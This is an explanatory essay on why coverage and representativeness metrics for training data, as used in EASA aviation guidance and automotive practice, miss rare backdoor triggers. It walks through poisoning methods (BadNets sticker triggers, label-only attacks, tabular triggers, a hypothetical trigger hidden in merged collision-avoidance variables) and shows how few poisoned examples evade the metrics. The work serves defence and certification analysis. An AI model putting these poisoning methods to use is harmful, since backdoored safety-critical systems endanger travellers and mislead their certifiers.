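# Why dataset coverage and representativeness metrics miss rare backdoor triggers

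## What dataset metrics measure and what a backdoor trigger is

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples, so its safety depends partly on which examples its developers collected. Engineers who build driving and flight systems therefore measure their training data before relying on it, to check whether it includes every condition the system will meet and whether each condition appears about as often as it does in operation. Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion or alteration of training examples to change what a model learns. An attacker can add examples that tie a rare pattern to one chosen behaviour while barely changing either measurement.

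### Conditions, coverage and representativeness

The measurements start from an operational design domain (ODD), the stated set of conditions under which engineers intend a system to work. The concept comes from the car industry. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) quotes the standards body SAE's definition, which includes environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions along with traffic and roadway characteristics. For aircraft, *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes an ODD as a list of parameters, the range of values each may take and, where it matters, how often those values occur.

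Developers of a dataset of road-sign photographs from car cameras might tag each image with four factors: weather (clear or rain), road type (urban or rural), time of day (day or night) and the car's speed (up to 50 km/h or above). Two values for each factor make 16 combinations, such as a rainy rural night at high speed. Real schemes are larger. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) adds traffic density to the same four factors and gets 32 combinations, with only two values per factor.

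Completeness is the extent to which a dataset contains examples from every part of the ODD. Coverage measures completeness, usually as the share of listed conditions or combinations with at least one example. If the road-sign images come from 12 of the 16 combinations, coverage is 75%. *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), a report from the European standards body ETSI, uses the same fraction, categories present over categories required, and gives the example of a retailer whose sales records come from eight of ten regions. (ETSI uses "completeness" to mean the absence of blank values in the records.) Some definitions require more than one example. *Representation Bias in Data* (2022), a survey, describes a version in which a group is covered only if it has a minimum number of records, say 100.

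Representativeness is the extent to which conditions occur in a dataset as often as they do in operation. A dataset can have full coverage and still be unrepresentative. If it rains during a fifth of the hours the cars will drive but only one image in fifty shows rain, the model will have relatively few rainy images to learn from, even if every combination of conditions is present. Engineers compare the two sets of frequencies with one of several distance formulas. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues compare the frequencies of whole combinations. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) compares one parameter at a time, and treats completeness and representativeness as complementary parts of the evidence that European aviation regulators expect.

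Engineers developed these metrics to catch accidental flaws in data collection. Stefani and colleagues say their representativeness check is meant to find underrepresented regions and mismatched distributions. Practitioners describe similar faults. For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 people at nine organisations, most of them in automotive work. One managed a product built on crash data from vehicle fleets. The most severe crashes destroy the recording hardware, so a file of 10,000 crashes can lack the 10% that account for 95% of fatal accidents. Another interviewee complained that "edge cases are drowned in the signal of the average". *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points to data gathered haphazardly from the internet, which often bias the trained system. These gaps are all unintentional, and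 the usual remedy is to collect or generate more data. Poisoning leaves no gap to fill, because the attacker adds examples to a dataset that may already be complete and well balanced.

### The stop sign with a sticker

A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and shows only when a trigger is present. The trigger is a pattern, such as a sticker or a phrase, and the target behaviour is the label or output that the attacker ties to it. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) describes the standard method for images, in which the attacker stamps the trigger on some of the training images and relabels those images as the target class. The poisoning rate, written ε, is the share of training examples that are poisoned.

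In *BadNets*, an early demonstration of a backdoor attack, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used 8,612 images of US traffic signs, classed as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. They copied some of the stop-sign images and pasted a small picture, about the size of a Post-it note, onto the bottom of the sign in each copy. The picture was a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, depending on the attack. They labelled the altered copies as speed-limit signs and added them to the training set, where the clean originals kept their correct labels.

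Training adjusts a network until its predictions match the labels. A plain stop sign was still labeled "stop", but a copy with the yellow square was labeled "speed limit". The square was the only difference between the two pictures, so the network could fit both labels only by learning to recognize the square. Gu and colleagues found signs of this in the last convolutional layer, the final stage of image processing before the network assigns a class, where some groups of neurons became active only when the trigger was present.

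The backdoored networks classified between 90% and 94% of the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it note on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. On ordinary images, the yellow-square network averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for a network without a backdoor, which is close enough to pass a validation test. Performance on clean images was not entirely normal, though. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9% with the yellow square and to 76.3% with the bomb, and a class-by-class check might have caught the larger drop.

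This experiment does not establish how few images an attacker needs. Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who runs the whole training process, and they do not report how many signs they poisoned. In their companion test on handwritten digits, the attack worked when poisoned images made up 10% of the training set. Attacks have since worked with much smaller amounts. *AI Integrity* (2026) cites an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which 250 documents were enough to backdoor a language model.

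Besides stickers, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) lists faint patterns blended into an image, natural accessories such as glasses, and geometric warps as triggers. The survey separates attacks with wrong labels from "clean-label" attacks, in which the poisoned images keep plausible labels. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025), an ordinary traffic cone set off the backdoor in four real driving scenes. Dey and Islam study FLIP, an attack that alters only labels. Changing 1,500 of 50,000 labels (ε = 3%) made the trained model assign 99.7% of triggered test images from one class to the attacker's class, although no training image contained the trigger.

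### Three properties of a metric

A dataset metric's ability to detect a backdoor depends on whether it includes the feature that forms the trigger, whether it combines features with labels, and whether a few examples can noticeably change its value.

The road-sign dataset has tags for weather, road type, time of day and speed, but not for stickers, so a stickered stop sign on a clear urban day counts as one more image of a clear urban day. Kaakai and colleagues call this kind of data "novelty": points that lie inside the operational design domain (ODD) as described, but would lie outside it if the description had one more parameter. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes a second type of coverage, the share of recorded driving data that fits the engineers' catalogue of scenarios. This measure doesn't reveal the sticker either, because a stickered stop sign fits the catalogue as well as any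 other stop sign.

Missing tags also matter when there is no attacker. In a test set of railway images, Sahu and Carlan found 712 of the 714 possible pairs of tags, or 99.71% coverage. The weather tags included sun, rain and cloud but not fog. When they added artificial fog to the images, the model's score for marking out the parts of the scene fell from 57.68% to 43.87%. Engineers can add a tag for fog if they think of it, but a tag for a trigger is much harder to add because the attacker picks the pattern and keeps it secret. Sometimes the engineers will already have a suitable tag by luck. For example, a scheme that records traffic cones would include the trigger from the lane-detection attack.

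A backdoor combines a pattern with a label, so even a list of every conceivable feature would leave out half of it. Coverage metrics often exclude labels by design. The one that Sahu and Carlan apply uses descriptive tags other than the class the model has to predict. Checks on labels tend to leave out the pattern instead. ETSI measures label quality as the share of labels that match an expert's answer. In its example of ten labels from a self-driving dataset, seven are correct, and the result would be 70% whether the three errors were random or all on objects with the same sticker.

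A single image can change the simplest kind of coverage because, as Sahu and Carlan point out, one data point is enough to satisfy a combination. This sensitivity is of little use against poisoning, since a poisoned image changes coverage only if it falls into an empty combination, and then coverage rises, which an engineer would take for an improvement. If a combination needs at least 100 examples, a dozen poisoned images change nothing unless the count was already just short of that threshold. Representativeness depends on each condition's share of the dataset. Ten planted images in a set of 10,000 (ε = 0.1%) can shift the proportion of rain or of rural roads by at most a tenth of a percentage point, and by less if the attacker spreads them across conditions in the usual proportions.

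### Ten photographs, two sets of labels

Datasets A and B in the table contain the same ten road-sign photographs with the same tags, but some of the labels differ. In A, an annotator has carelessly mislabeled rows 2 and 3. In B, an attacker has labeled both stop signs that have a sticker, in rows 1 and 3, as "speed limit". The table includes a sticker column for the reader, but the developers' own list of conditions does not include stickers.

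| Row | Sign shown | Weather | Road | Time | Speed (km/h) | Sticker | Label in A | Label in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | Clear | Urban | Day | Up to 50 | Yes | Stop | Speed limit |
| 2 | Stop | Clear | Urban | Day | Up to 50 | No | Speed limit | Stop |
| 3 | Stop | Rain | Urban | Night | Up to 50 | Yes | Speed limit | Speed limit |
| 4 | Stop | Clear | Rural | Day | Up to 50 | No | Stop | Stop |
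| 5 | Stop | Rain | Rural | Day | Up to 50 | No | Stop | Stop |
| 6 | Stop | Clear | Urban | Night | Up to 50 | No | Stop | Stop |
| 7 | Stop | Rain | Urban | Day | Up to 50 | No | Stop | Stop |
| 8 | Speed limit | Clear | Rural | Day | Above 50 | No | Speed limit | Speed limit |
| 9 | Speed limit | Rain | Rural | Night | Above 50 | No | Speed limit | Speed limit |
| 10 | Speed limit | Clear | Rural | Night | Above 50 | No | Speed limit | Speed limit |

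Datasets A and B each have six images in clear weather and four in rain, five urban and five rural, six by day and four by night, seven at low speed and three at high speed, and two with a sticker. Both cover nine of the 16 combinations of weather, road type, time of day and speed, or 56%. Both have five labels of each kind, and eight of the ten labels in each dataset are correct. The labels differ between datasets only in rows 1 and 2, which have the same values for all four factors, so a full cross-tabulation of labels against those factors is also the same for A and B.

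The two datasets differ only in how often the sticker and the label "speed limit" occur together. In A, one of the two stickered signs and four of the eight others have that label, so the sticker gives no information about the label. In B, both stickered signs have it, compared with three of the eight others. The share of stickered signs that have a given label is a label-conditional statistic, meaning one that describes how labels vary among examples that share a given feature.

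Unlike the plain counts, this share doesn't change when photographs without stickers are added. If 9,990 were added to the original ten, stickered signs would make up only 0.02% of the data, but 100% of the stickered signs in B would still be labelled "speed limit". Two examples are weak evidence, though, because if half of all labels were "speed limit", both would have that label by chance a quarter of the time. An engineer also needs the sticker column to compute the share, and for the label-only attack that Dey and Islam study, every entry in that column would be "no".

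## The European aviation safety agency's requirements for training data

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects a company seeking approval for a machine-learning system to show that the system's training data is complete and representative. EASA explained how in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The paper consists largely of numbered objectives for applicants, most with methods that EASA expects to accept as proof. It covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, such as a camera-based landing aid. EASA calls the paper a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, and intends it as a basis for formal rules.

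### Completeness, representativeness and cells

Objective DA-04 requires the applicant to document quality requirements for all its training and test data. These requirements must cover the data's relevance, origin, format, accuracy, labeling, and traceability from source to use. They must also cover protection against corruption, completeness, representativeness, and the separation of training data from test data. Under DM-07, the applicant must verify the data against these requirements throughout data management. Under DM-08, the applicant must confirm that the operational design domain (ODD) and the datasets are appropriate.

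To assess completeness, EASA suggests dividing the ODD into cells. Each operating parameter, such as altitude, is one dimension, which engineers divide into as many intervals as it needs. The cells, which EASA calls hypercubes, fill the whole space of possible inputs, and engineers count the data points in each one. This extends the 16 combinations of the road-sign dataset to numerical parameters. Stefani and colleagues, whose method comes from the German Aerospace Center, also count covered conditions.

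Suppose a landing camera's ODD has ten altitude bands, four times of day and five levels of visibility. That makes 200 cells, so a dataset of 10,000 images has 50 per cell on average. An attacker adds 20 images (ε = 0.2%), each in a different cell. Each image shows a small marking beside the runway and is labelled with a false runway position. The image count in each of those 20 cells rises from about 50 to about 51.

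EASA also mentions principal component analysis, which plots a dataset in two or three dimensions along the directions in which it varies most. Engineers check the plot for empty areas and dense clusters. A small marking in one image out of 500 adds very little to the total variation, so it probably won't show up. If the altered images did form a cluster, an engineer following EASA's advice would thin it out or add data elsewhere, and might never look at the labels.

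For representativeness, EASA wants applicants to verify that the data is an independent sample from the right distribution. It suggests standard statistical tests for simple parameters such as altitude, time of day or image brightness. One is the chi-square test, which compares the number of examples in each category with the number that engineers expect from operation. If exactly a fifth of 10,000 images show rain, the same share as in operation, and an attacker adds ten rainy images, the chi-square statistic rises from 0 to 0.04. At the usual 5% significance level, the test flags a mismatch only above 3.84. The attacker could add 98 rainy images, almost 1% of the dataset, without reaching that level. If only a fifth of the added images showed rain, the statistic would stay at 0 however many the attacker added.

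EASA accepts that such parameters may be too shallow for images, because nobody can list every possible background. One alternative is a "distribution discriminator", a function that returns the probability that a dataset comes from the expected distribution. EASA says one advantage is that engineers can check such a function with unlabelled data. But a discriminator that receives only images cannot detect false labels. It would return the same probability for datasets A and B in the ten-row table, because they contain the same photographs.

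EASA covers labels under data accuracy, where it lists errors that applicants should look for. They include differences between cameras, reliance on a single source, poor sampling, and mistakes in cleaning or annotation. These are all accidents, but a search for annotation mistakes can also turn up a poisoned label. If reviewers check a random 5% of the labels in the landing dataset, they have a 64% chance of seeing at least one of the 20 false ones. On average they would find only one, which would look like an ordinary mistake.

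The guidance comes closer to describing a trigger where EASA advises applicants to pay attention to "the detection and management of novelties" while they define the ODD. Kaakai and colleagues use "novelties" for data such as the stickered stop sign. This part of the guidance gives no method for finding them.

### Where EASA deals with poisoning

Objective DA-04 covers data corruption only "while stored, processed, or transmitted". Engineers can detect this with a checksum, a short code computed from a file that changes if the file changes. If an attacker poisoned a photograph or its label before the company received it, the checksum can only confirm that the poisoned version has not changed since.

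Outside data makes this more likely, and EASA allows applicants to use both open-source data and data from contractors. They may trace such data back to a later stage of the pipeline instead of its real source if they explain how it got from one to the other. Applicants can also outsource annotation, in which case they set quality requirements for the supplier.

In a note under DA-04, EASA treats intentional corruption of data separately, as "data set poisoning", and refers to Section C.6.1 for the relevant objectives. That section contains general provisions for organisations, such as reviewing their processes and making their systems open to audit. Under ORG-02, the provision that concerns poisoning, an organisation should continuously assess information security risks through design, production and operation. EASA suggests considering two scenarios from a 2021 report by ENISA, the EU's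 cybersecurity agency. One is poisoning of the training, validation and test data, and the other is denial of service, in which malformed or specially built inputs overload the system. EASA attaches no metric, threshold or test of the dataset to the provision.

The Concept Paper's objectives on information security are more specific. Applicants should identify threats to each system and its datasets (including poisoning), document how they will reduce the risk, and verify that their measures work. EASA gives one example of a verification technique, STRIP, which engineers could apply before a model enters service. STRIP blends an input image with a series of other images and records the model's predictions. The predictions vary across the blends for an ordinary image but tend to stay on the attacker's target for an image with a trigger.

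STRIP tests how a trained model reacts to particular inputs, so it can reveal a backdoor only if some of those inputs contain the trigger. Engineers who ran it on clean test images would miss the backdoor. They would have a better chance with the training images, since in most attacks some of these contain the trigger. EASA does not specify which inputs to use.

### The MLEAP experiments

The Concept Paper left open which methods work in practice, and EASA commissioned a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find out. According to EASA, it ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million in EU funding. The partners were Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues summarise the results in *MLEAP* (2024).

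The project had three use cases:

- **Air traffic control speech.** A model transcribes controllers' spoken instructions. The researchers aimed for a word error rate of 10% despite background noise, fast speech, and accents that included French and Chinese.
- **Aircraft inspection.** A model looks for damage such as dents and lightning strikes in images of aircraft, with a target accuracy of 95%.
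- **Collision avoidance for drones.** A neural network reproduces the lookup tables of ACAS Xu, a system that keeps other aircraft at a safe distance from a drone.

The researchers drew on more than 80 references, from academic methods to commercial tools, and selected those that seemed applicable. They tried the methods first on small practice datasets, then on larger familiar ones, and finally on the aviation data. They also identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, in three groups: the development process, other aspects of data quality, and technical requirements that shape the operational design domain (ODD).

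Ideally, a method would measure these factors one at a time. Belkacem and colleagues found that none of the tested methods could isolate even a subset of them, partly because most had been designed for other purposes. They call the resulting information "fuzzy" and say that experts must analyze it rigorously. Their results covered tables and images, but the experiments on numerical representations of speech produced nothing helpful. Still, they dismissed few of the methods outright and consider the rest useful as parts of a wider assessment.

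This weakens the case for using the same metrics to look for attacks. An odd result could come from a badly defined ODD, a fault in data collection or a planted set of examples, and a method that mixes the factors doesn't show which one caused it. The researchers recommend also using feedback from the trained model, which can expose biases that a comparison with the ODD misses. Using that feedback to find a backdoor runs into the same difficulty as STRIP.

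In their summary of the data experiments, Belkacem and colleagues describe no test with deliberately corrupted training examples. The project's robustness work did use corrupted data, but only to test whether a trained model keeps working when its inputs are noisy or altered, which is a different problem from poisoning.

### Rules and proposals since 2024

EASA wrote ORG-02 while it was preparing organisations for Part-IS, the new EU rules on information security in aviation. Jones Day's *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity EASA Part-IS Sets New Information Security Obligations* (2026) gives the compliance dates as 16 October 2025 or 22 February 2026, depending on the type of organisation. The Concept Paper gives poisoning during development as an example of a risk that organisations must manage under these rules. Many aviation companies are therefore already legally required to manage the risk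 of poisoning, but EASA's detailed guidance on completeness and representativeness is not law.

On 10 November 2025, EASA took a step towards binding rules on data with a proposal called NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications responding to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In statements published in Halldale's trade article *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that training, validation and test data must accurately represent operating conditions. It also mentions traceability, independence between datasets, quality controls, labelling and bias. EASA does not list poisoning there, though the part of the AI Act to which the proposal responds does cover it.

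A second proposal is supposed to connect this general framework to existing aviation regulations. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that this proposal would follow in 2026. In a September 2026 paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists NPA 2025-07 among its recent work but no successor. That same month, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) described the agency as still moving toward requirements for specific domains. The second proposal would be a natural place to connect data quality with security, since EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking list Part-IS among the related regulations.

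The technical guidance is also unfinished. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. EASA also expects to refine its methods for data quality as EUROCAE and SAE develop a joint industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983. The two standards bodies were still drafting it when Issue 02 appeared. EASA's September 2026 paper does not mention the standard.

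### The AI Act and other standards

The EU AI Act also treats data quality and data poisoning separately. Article 10 requires the data for a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate. The Act affects aircraft indirectly, through an amendment to the EU's basic aviation regulation that EASA must apply alongside its own safety rules.

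One clause of Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety. A backdoor could count as such a bias, since it makes the model systematically wrong about one kind of input, but EASA seems to treat the clause as a matter of ethics. Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, quote it on a page about ethics, next to objectives on matters such as unfair bias and personal data.

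European standards bodies are writing technical standards to go with the Act. The draft cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, covers measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks on training data and on ready-made components that developers build into their models.

Two international standards from 2024 deal mainly with data quality and accidental faults. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, specifically unsafe behaviour that results from inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware faults. Carmakers have a separate cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434. ISO/IEC 5259-2 defines measures of data quality for machine learning, including completeness, balance, diversity and representativeness.

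### Whether a security finding reopens the data evidence

Regulators treat data quality and poisoning as largely separate concerns. The Concept Paper groups its objectives into blocks, with completeness and representativeness under AI assurance and information security under trustworthiness analysis. EASA lets applicants make up for gaps in AI assurance, but not in information security, with extra safeguards such as a monitor that hands control to a conventional backup system.

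EASA's security and data requirements partly overlap. The security objectives cover datasets as well as finished systems, and any security requirements that apply to the machine-learning component become part of its specification. EASA also notes that some of the security controls in ENISA's report resemble its own objectives for AI assurance. In its September 2026 paper, EASA combines the two concerns in a question it suggests regulators ask applicants: "How were datasets selected, labelled, protected and representative?"

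None of these provisions requires an applicant to reassess the completeness and representativeness evidence when the security analysis shows that an attacker could poison the data. Article 9 of the AI Act is more general and requires developers to consider how the Act's requirements interact when managing risks. A regulator could interpret this as a reason to reopen the data evidence, but the article doesn't mention that case.

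The omission matters because the data evidence can depend on the security findings. Suppose a company requires at least 100 images in every cell of its ODD, and one cell has 120. The security team then learns that an intruder had access to the computers of a contractor who supplied 40 of those images. The company's engineers can identify all 40 from its traceability records, but deleting them would leave the cell with 80, below the minimum. The Concept Paper covers this case, since applicants need a mechanism that keeps the data within its quality requirements after any cleaning step.

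The engineers might instead decide that the suspicion is too weak to justify deleting any images. The count then stays at 120, and the completeness evidence looks as good as before, although a third of the images behind it are suspect. Another count wouldn't help. The engineers would learn more by comparing the contractor's labels with those on similar images from other suppliers, but EASA's methods for completeness and representativeness don't call for this.

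## Counting covered conditions: a collision-avoidance dataset

EASA asks for evidence of completeness but gives no formula for measuring it. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center propose one in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* and test it on simulated flights. They divide the operational design domain (ODD) into cells and calculate the share of cells that contain data. They publish enough detail to work out how a few poisoned rows would affect that share.

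The test case is VerticalCAS, which advises a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close. Julian and Kochenderfer built it in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) as an open-source imitation of an early ACAS X system for large aircraft. Once a second, it issues one of nine advisories, ranging from "clear of conflict" to an urgent climb or descent. The advisory depends on five variables: the intruder's relative altitude, the vertical rates of the two aircraft, the time until they are closest, and the previous advisory.

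### From 55 million cells to 76,416

In the first step, grouping, engineers combine related variables, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, into one. Stefani and colleagues skipped this step because VerticalCAS has few variables.

The engineers then look for dependencies between variables. Some follow exactly from physics, while others have to be estimated from data. The two important ones in VerticalCAS follow from physics. The altitude gaps that can still lead to a collision depend on the time left, and the danger of an encounter depends on whether the aircraft are moving vertically toward or away from each other.

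These dependencies become constraints, which remove cells that engineers consider impossible or harmless. A near mid-air collision requires a vertical gap of less than 100 feet. The intruder flies level in these simulations, and the pilot's own aircraft climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second. With τ seconds left, the largest gap that still matters is therefore

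h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ) feet,

where 1,500 feet is the limit of the ODD. Ten seconds before the closest approach, any gap above 633 feet is irrelevant. From about 26 seconds upwards, the whole altitude range counts. Another constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically.

Binning divides each variable into intervals called bins, which form cells like those EASA suggests. Engineers can use narrower bins where a variable matters more for safety, but Stefani and colleagues kept the widths constant. For each of two variables, they put all the values in one bin.

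| Variable | Range | Original bins | Bins after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | nine advisories | 9 | 1 |

The original bins give 55,296,000 cells. Merging cuts this to 192,000, and the constraints leave 76,416 relevant cells. The last step is to calculate

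coverage = relevant cells with at least one row of data ÷ all relevant cells.

The method requires 100% coverage. Stefani and colleagues applied it to 1.97 million rows from earlier simulations, which occupied 6,455 of the 192,000 cells (3.36%) and 2,001 of the 76,416 relevant ones (2.62%). They expected low coverage because nobody had designed those simulations for it. They consider the list of empty cells the useful result, since engineers can turn those cells into new scenarios.

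Counting whole combinations of values is much stricter than counting one variable at a time. In a companion paper on representativeness, Stefani and colleagues also used 1.97 million rows of VerticalCAS data, with slightly different ranges. The data covered 64% of the bins for the aircraft's own vertical rate, 90% for relative altitude and 100% for time.

### Adding twenty poisoned rows

The following calculation is hypothetical. It treats the 1.97 million rows as a training set, to which an attacker adds 20 rows with false advisories as labels (ε ≈ 0.001%). The original rows record executed scenarios, and Stefani and colleagues did not study poisoning.

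If the new rows all fall into covered cells, coverage stays at 2,001 ÷ 76,416, or 2.62%. If they fall into 20 different empty cells, it rises to 2,021 ÷ 76,416, or 2.645%. The engineers would see slight progress and 20 fewer gaps, but the model's only example in each of those cells would be a false advisory.

Twenty rows may be too few for a working backdoor. In *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) poisoned tables of data on subjects such as loans and forest cover. For one kind of trigger, they set three columns to their most common values, a combination that appeared in no clean row. In most cases, this attack succeeded almost 100% of the time with a poisoning rate of 3% or less. When they used each column's minimum value instead, 0.4% was enough in all but one case. They did not test collision avoidance, but 0.4% of this dataset's 1.97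 million rows would be 7,880 rows. Coverage would stay at 2.62% if these all fell into covered cells, and would rise to 12.9% if each filled a different empty cell.

Adding data can never lower this kind of metric. Coverage is C ÷ N, where N is the number of relevant cells and C is the number that contain at least one row. Adding a row cannot empty a cell, so C either stays the same or increases. N depends on the ODD, the bins and the constraints, so it doesn't change with the data. If an attacker adds m rows, coverage therefore rises by at most m ÷ N, which is 0.026 percentage points for 20 rows. Coverage can't fall under a stricter rule either, such as a minimum of 100 rows per cell, because no cell's count goes down. An attacker who replaces existing rows can lower coverage, but only by removing the last row from a cell.

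Software testers consider this one-way behaviour desirable. Teaching slides from the University of Maryland give the rule that extra test cases cannot make an adequately tested program inadequately tested. The rule makes sense for tests because they don't change the program. Extra training examples do change the model, so they can make it less safe even as they make the dataset more complete.

The proof depends on a fixed denominator. *AgentAssay* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, includes a coverage measure that instead divides the number of paths seen by Chao1, an estimate of how many paths an agent could take. Chao1 rises with the number of paths that testers have seen exactly once. Suppose they have seen 100 paths, ten of them once and ten twice. Chao1 estimates 105 paths in total, which gives 95.2% coverage. One new path, seen once, lowers coverage to 94.3%. If the new path turns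 up 20 times, as it might with a repeated trigger, it doesn't add to the number of paths seen once, and coverage rises slightly to 95.3%. A harmless rare path would have the same effects.

### Triggers in merged variables

The previous advisory had nine values and the intruder's vertical rate had 32 bins. Merging across both variables puts 9 × 32 = 288 original cells into each remaining cell.

Suppose an attacker uses these two variables to form a trigger, combining a previous advisory of "do not descend" with an intruder climbing at about 1,000 feet per minute. The target behaviour is "clear of conflict". Under the original binning, the poisoned rows would have cells of their own unless clean rows had the same combination. After merging, they share cells with every row that has a similar altitude, own vertical rate and time, whatever the previous advisory or the intruder's vertical rate.

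Stefani and colleagues did this merging because they wanted to know whether the data included the relevant encounter geometries. The previous advisory keeps the system's advice consistent from one second to the next, and the intruder's vertical rate never varied in their scenarios. They warn that grouping variables can hide distinctions that matter for safety, and they suggest a sensitivity analysis to check. But this advice is for the grouping step, which they skipped, and not for the later merging.

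Merging the previous advisory also hides gaps unrelated to an attack. Julian and Kochenderfer trained nine networks, one for each previous advisory. If every row in a cell had the same previous advisory, the cell would count as covered even though eight of the nine networks had no data there. Faults can also depend on the previous advisory. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) describes a collision-avoidance network that advised a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute and then unsafely reversed to an urgent descent.

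The intruder's vertical rate would be a worse place to hide a trigger in this dataset because it never varies, so an engineer who listed the values in that column would immediately notice a different one. A trigger also works only if the model receives the variable it uses. Julian and Kochenderfer left the intruder's rate out of their networks' inputs, so poisoned rows could not have taught those networks to react to it.

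The constraints also exclude data that could be poisoned. Of the 6,455 cells that contained data, 4,454 were outside the relevant set, so any poisoned rows in them would not count towards the final figure. Some of these cells could still be dangerous. Suppose the intruder is 1,000 feet above, the pilot's aircraft is descending slowly, and 30 seconds remain. The method removes this encounter because the gap is growing. But a backdoor could make the system advise a climb at 2,500 feet per minute, which covers 1,250 feet in 30 seconds and could bring the aircraft up to the intruder's altitude. Removing these cells is safe only if the system gives sensible advice in them.

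For larger ODDs, Stefani and colleagues allow engineers to drop very unlikely combinations if the certification authority agrees. This would save a lot of testing, but an attacker could choose one of those combinations as a rare trigger.

### Whether finer bins would help

Undoing the merging and making the bins narrower would separate some triggers from ordinary data, but the number of cells would grow much faster than the data.

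Restoring the two merged variables returns the count to 55,296,000 cells before constraints are applied. Even if each of the 1.97 million rows fell into a different cell, coverage would be 3.6%. Full coverage would take at least 28 times as much data. Halving the bin widths of the four numerical variables multiplies the number of cells by 16, to about 885 million, and lowers the maximum coverage to 0.2%.

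The constraints would also remove a smaller share of the cells. If both aircraft can change altitude, the vertical gap can close at up to 6,400 feet per minute, so the entire altitude range is relevant when at least about 13 seconds remain before the closest approach, instead of 26.

Finer bins make the effect of poisoning on total coverage even smaller. Twenty newly filled cells out of 55,296,000 raise coverage by about 0.00004 percentage points, compared with 0.026 with the coarser bins. Engineers could inspect individual cells instead, and the poisoned rows might be the only ones in a cell. But cells with only a few rows would be common in such a sparse grid, so the engineers would still need to compare labels.

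Useful bins can also be only so narrow, because finer bins need proportionally more data, as Stefani and colleagues note in their companion paper. For a variable with a very small range, they used 20 bins instead of 100 to avoid leaving too few rows in each. They also want a statistically calculated minimum number of rows per bin, because one row is too few to estimate a frequency reliably. A higher minimum would make the representativeness figures more reliable, but extra rows would still never count against the dataset.

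Engineers could also add variables for suspected triggers, but each yes-or-no variable doubles the number of cells. Twenty of them would turn 76,416 cells into about 80 billion. Counting only combinations of two or three variables keeps the total manageable, but engineers would still have to guess the right variables.

### What a covered cell proves

Stefani and colleagues state that coverage does not show correct behaviour. A cell counts as covered whether or not the system gave the right advice. They also measure only the inputs, not the representation that the network learns from them. A network can place very different inputs close together in its internal representation and similar inputs far apart. Full input coverage therefore doesn't guarantee that tests have exercised the network's internal states evenly.

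To explain the gap between covering a cell and finding a fault, they cite a model from conventional software testing. Voas (1990), in *A dynamic failure model for performing propagation and infection analysis*, set out to find the places in a program where faults can easily hide. A test reveals a fault only if three things happen in order:

- **Execution:** the test runs the faulty code.
- **Infection:** the fault produces a wrong value inside the program.
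- **Propagation:** the wrong value changes the output.

*An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2020) shows how a fault can pass the first two stages and still stay hidden. In its example, a program should add 2 to a number and then take the remainder after division by 4, but it multiplies by 3 instead of adding 2. With an input of 5, the faulty line gives 15 instead of 7, but both leave a remainder of 3, so the output is correct. With an input of 4, the program returns 0 instead of 2, and the test fails.

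Voas and Miller, in *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, estimate three probabilities by experiment: how often random inputs reach a line, how often changing that line changes the program's internal values, and how often altering one of those values changes the output. The chance that a test reveals a particular fault is the product of the three. In their illustrations, the second probability is 34.5% and the third is 30%. If one test in a hundred reached the line, about one test in a thousand would reveal the fault.

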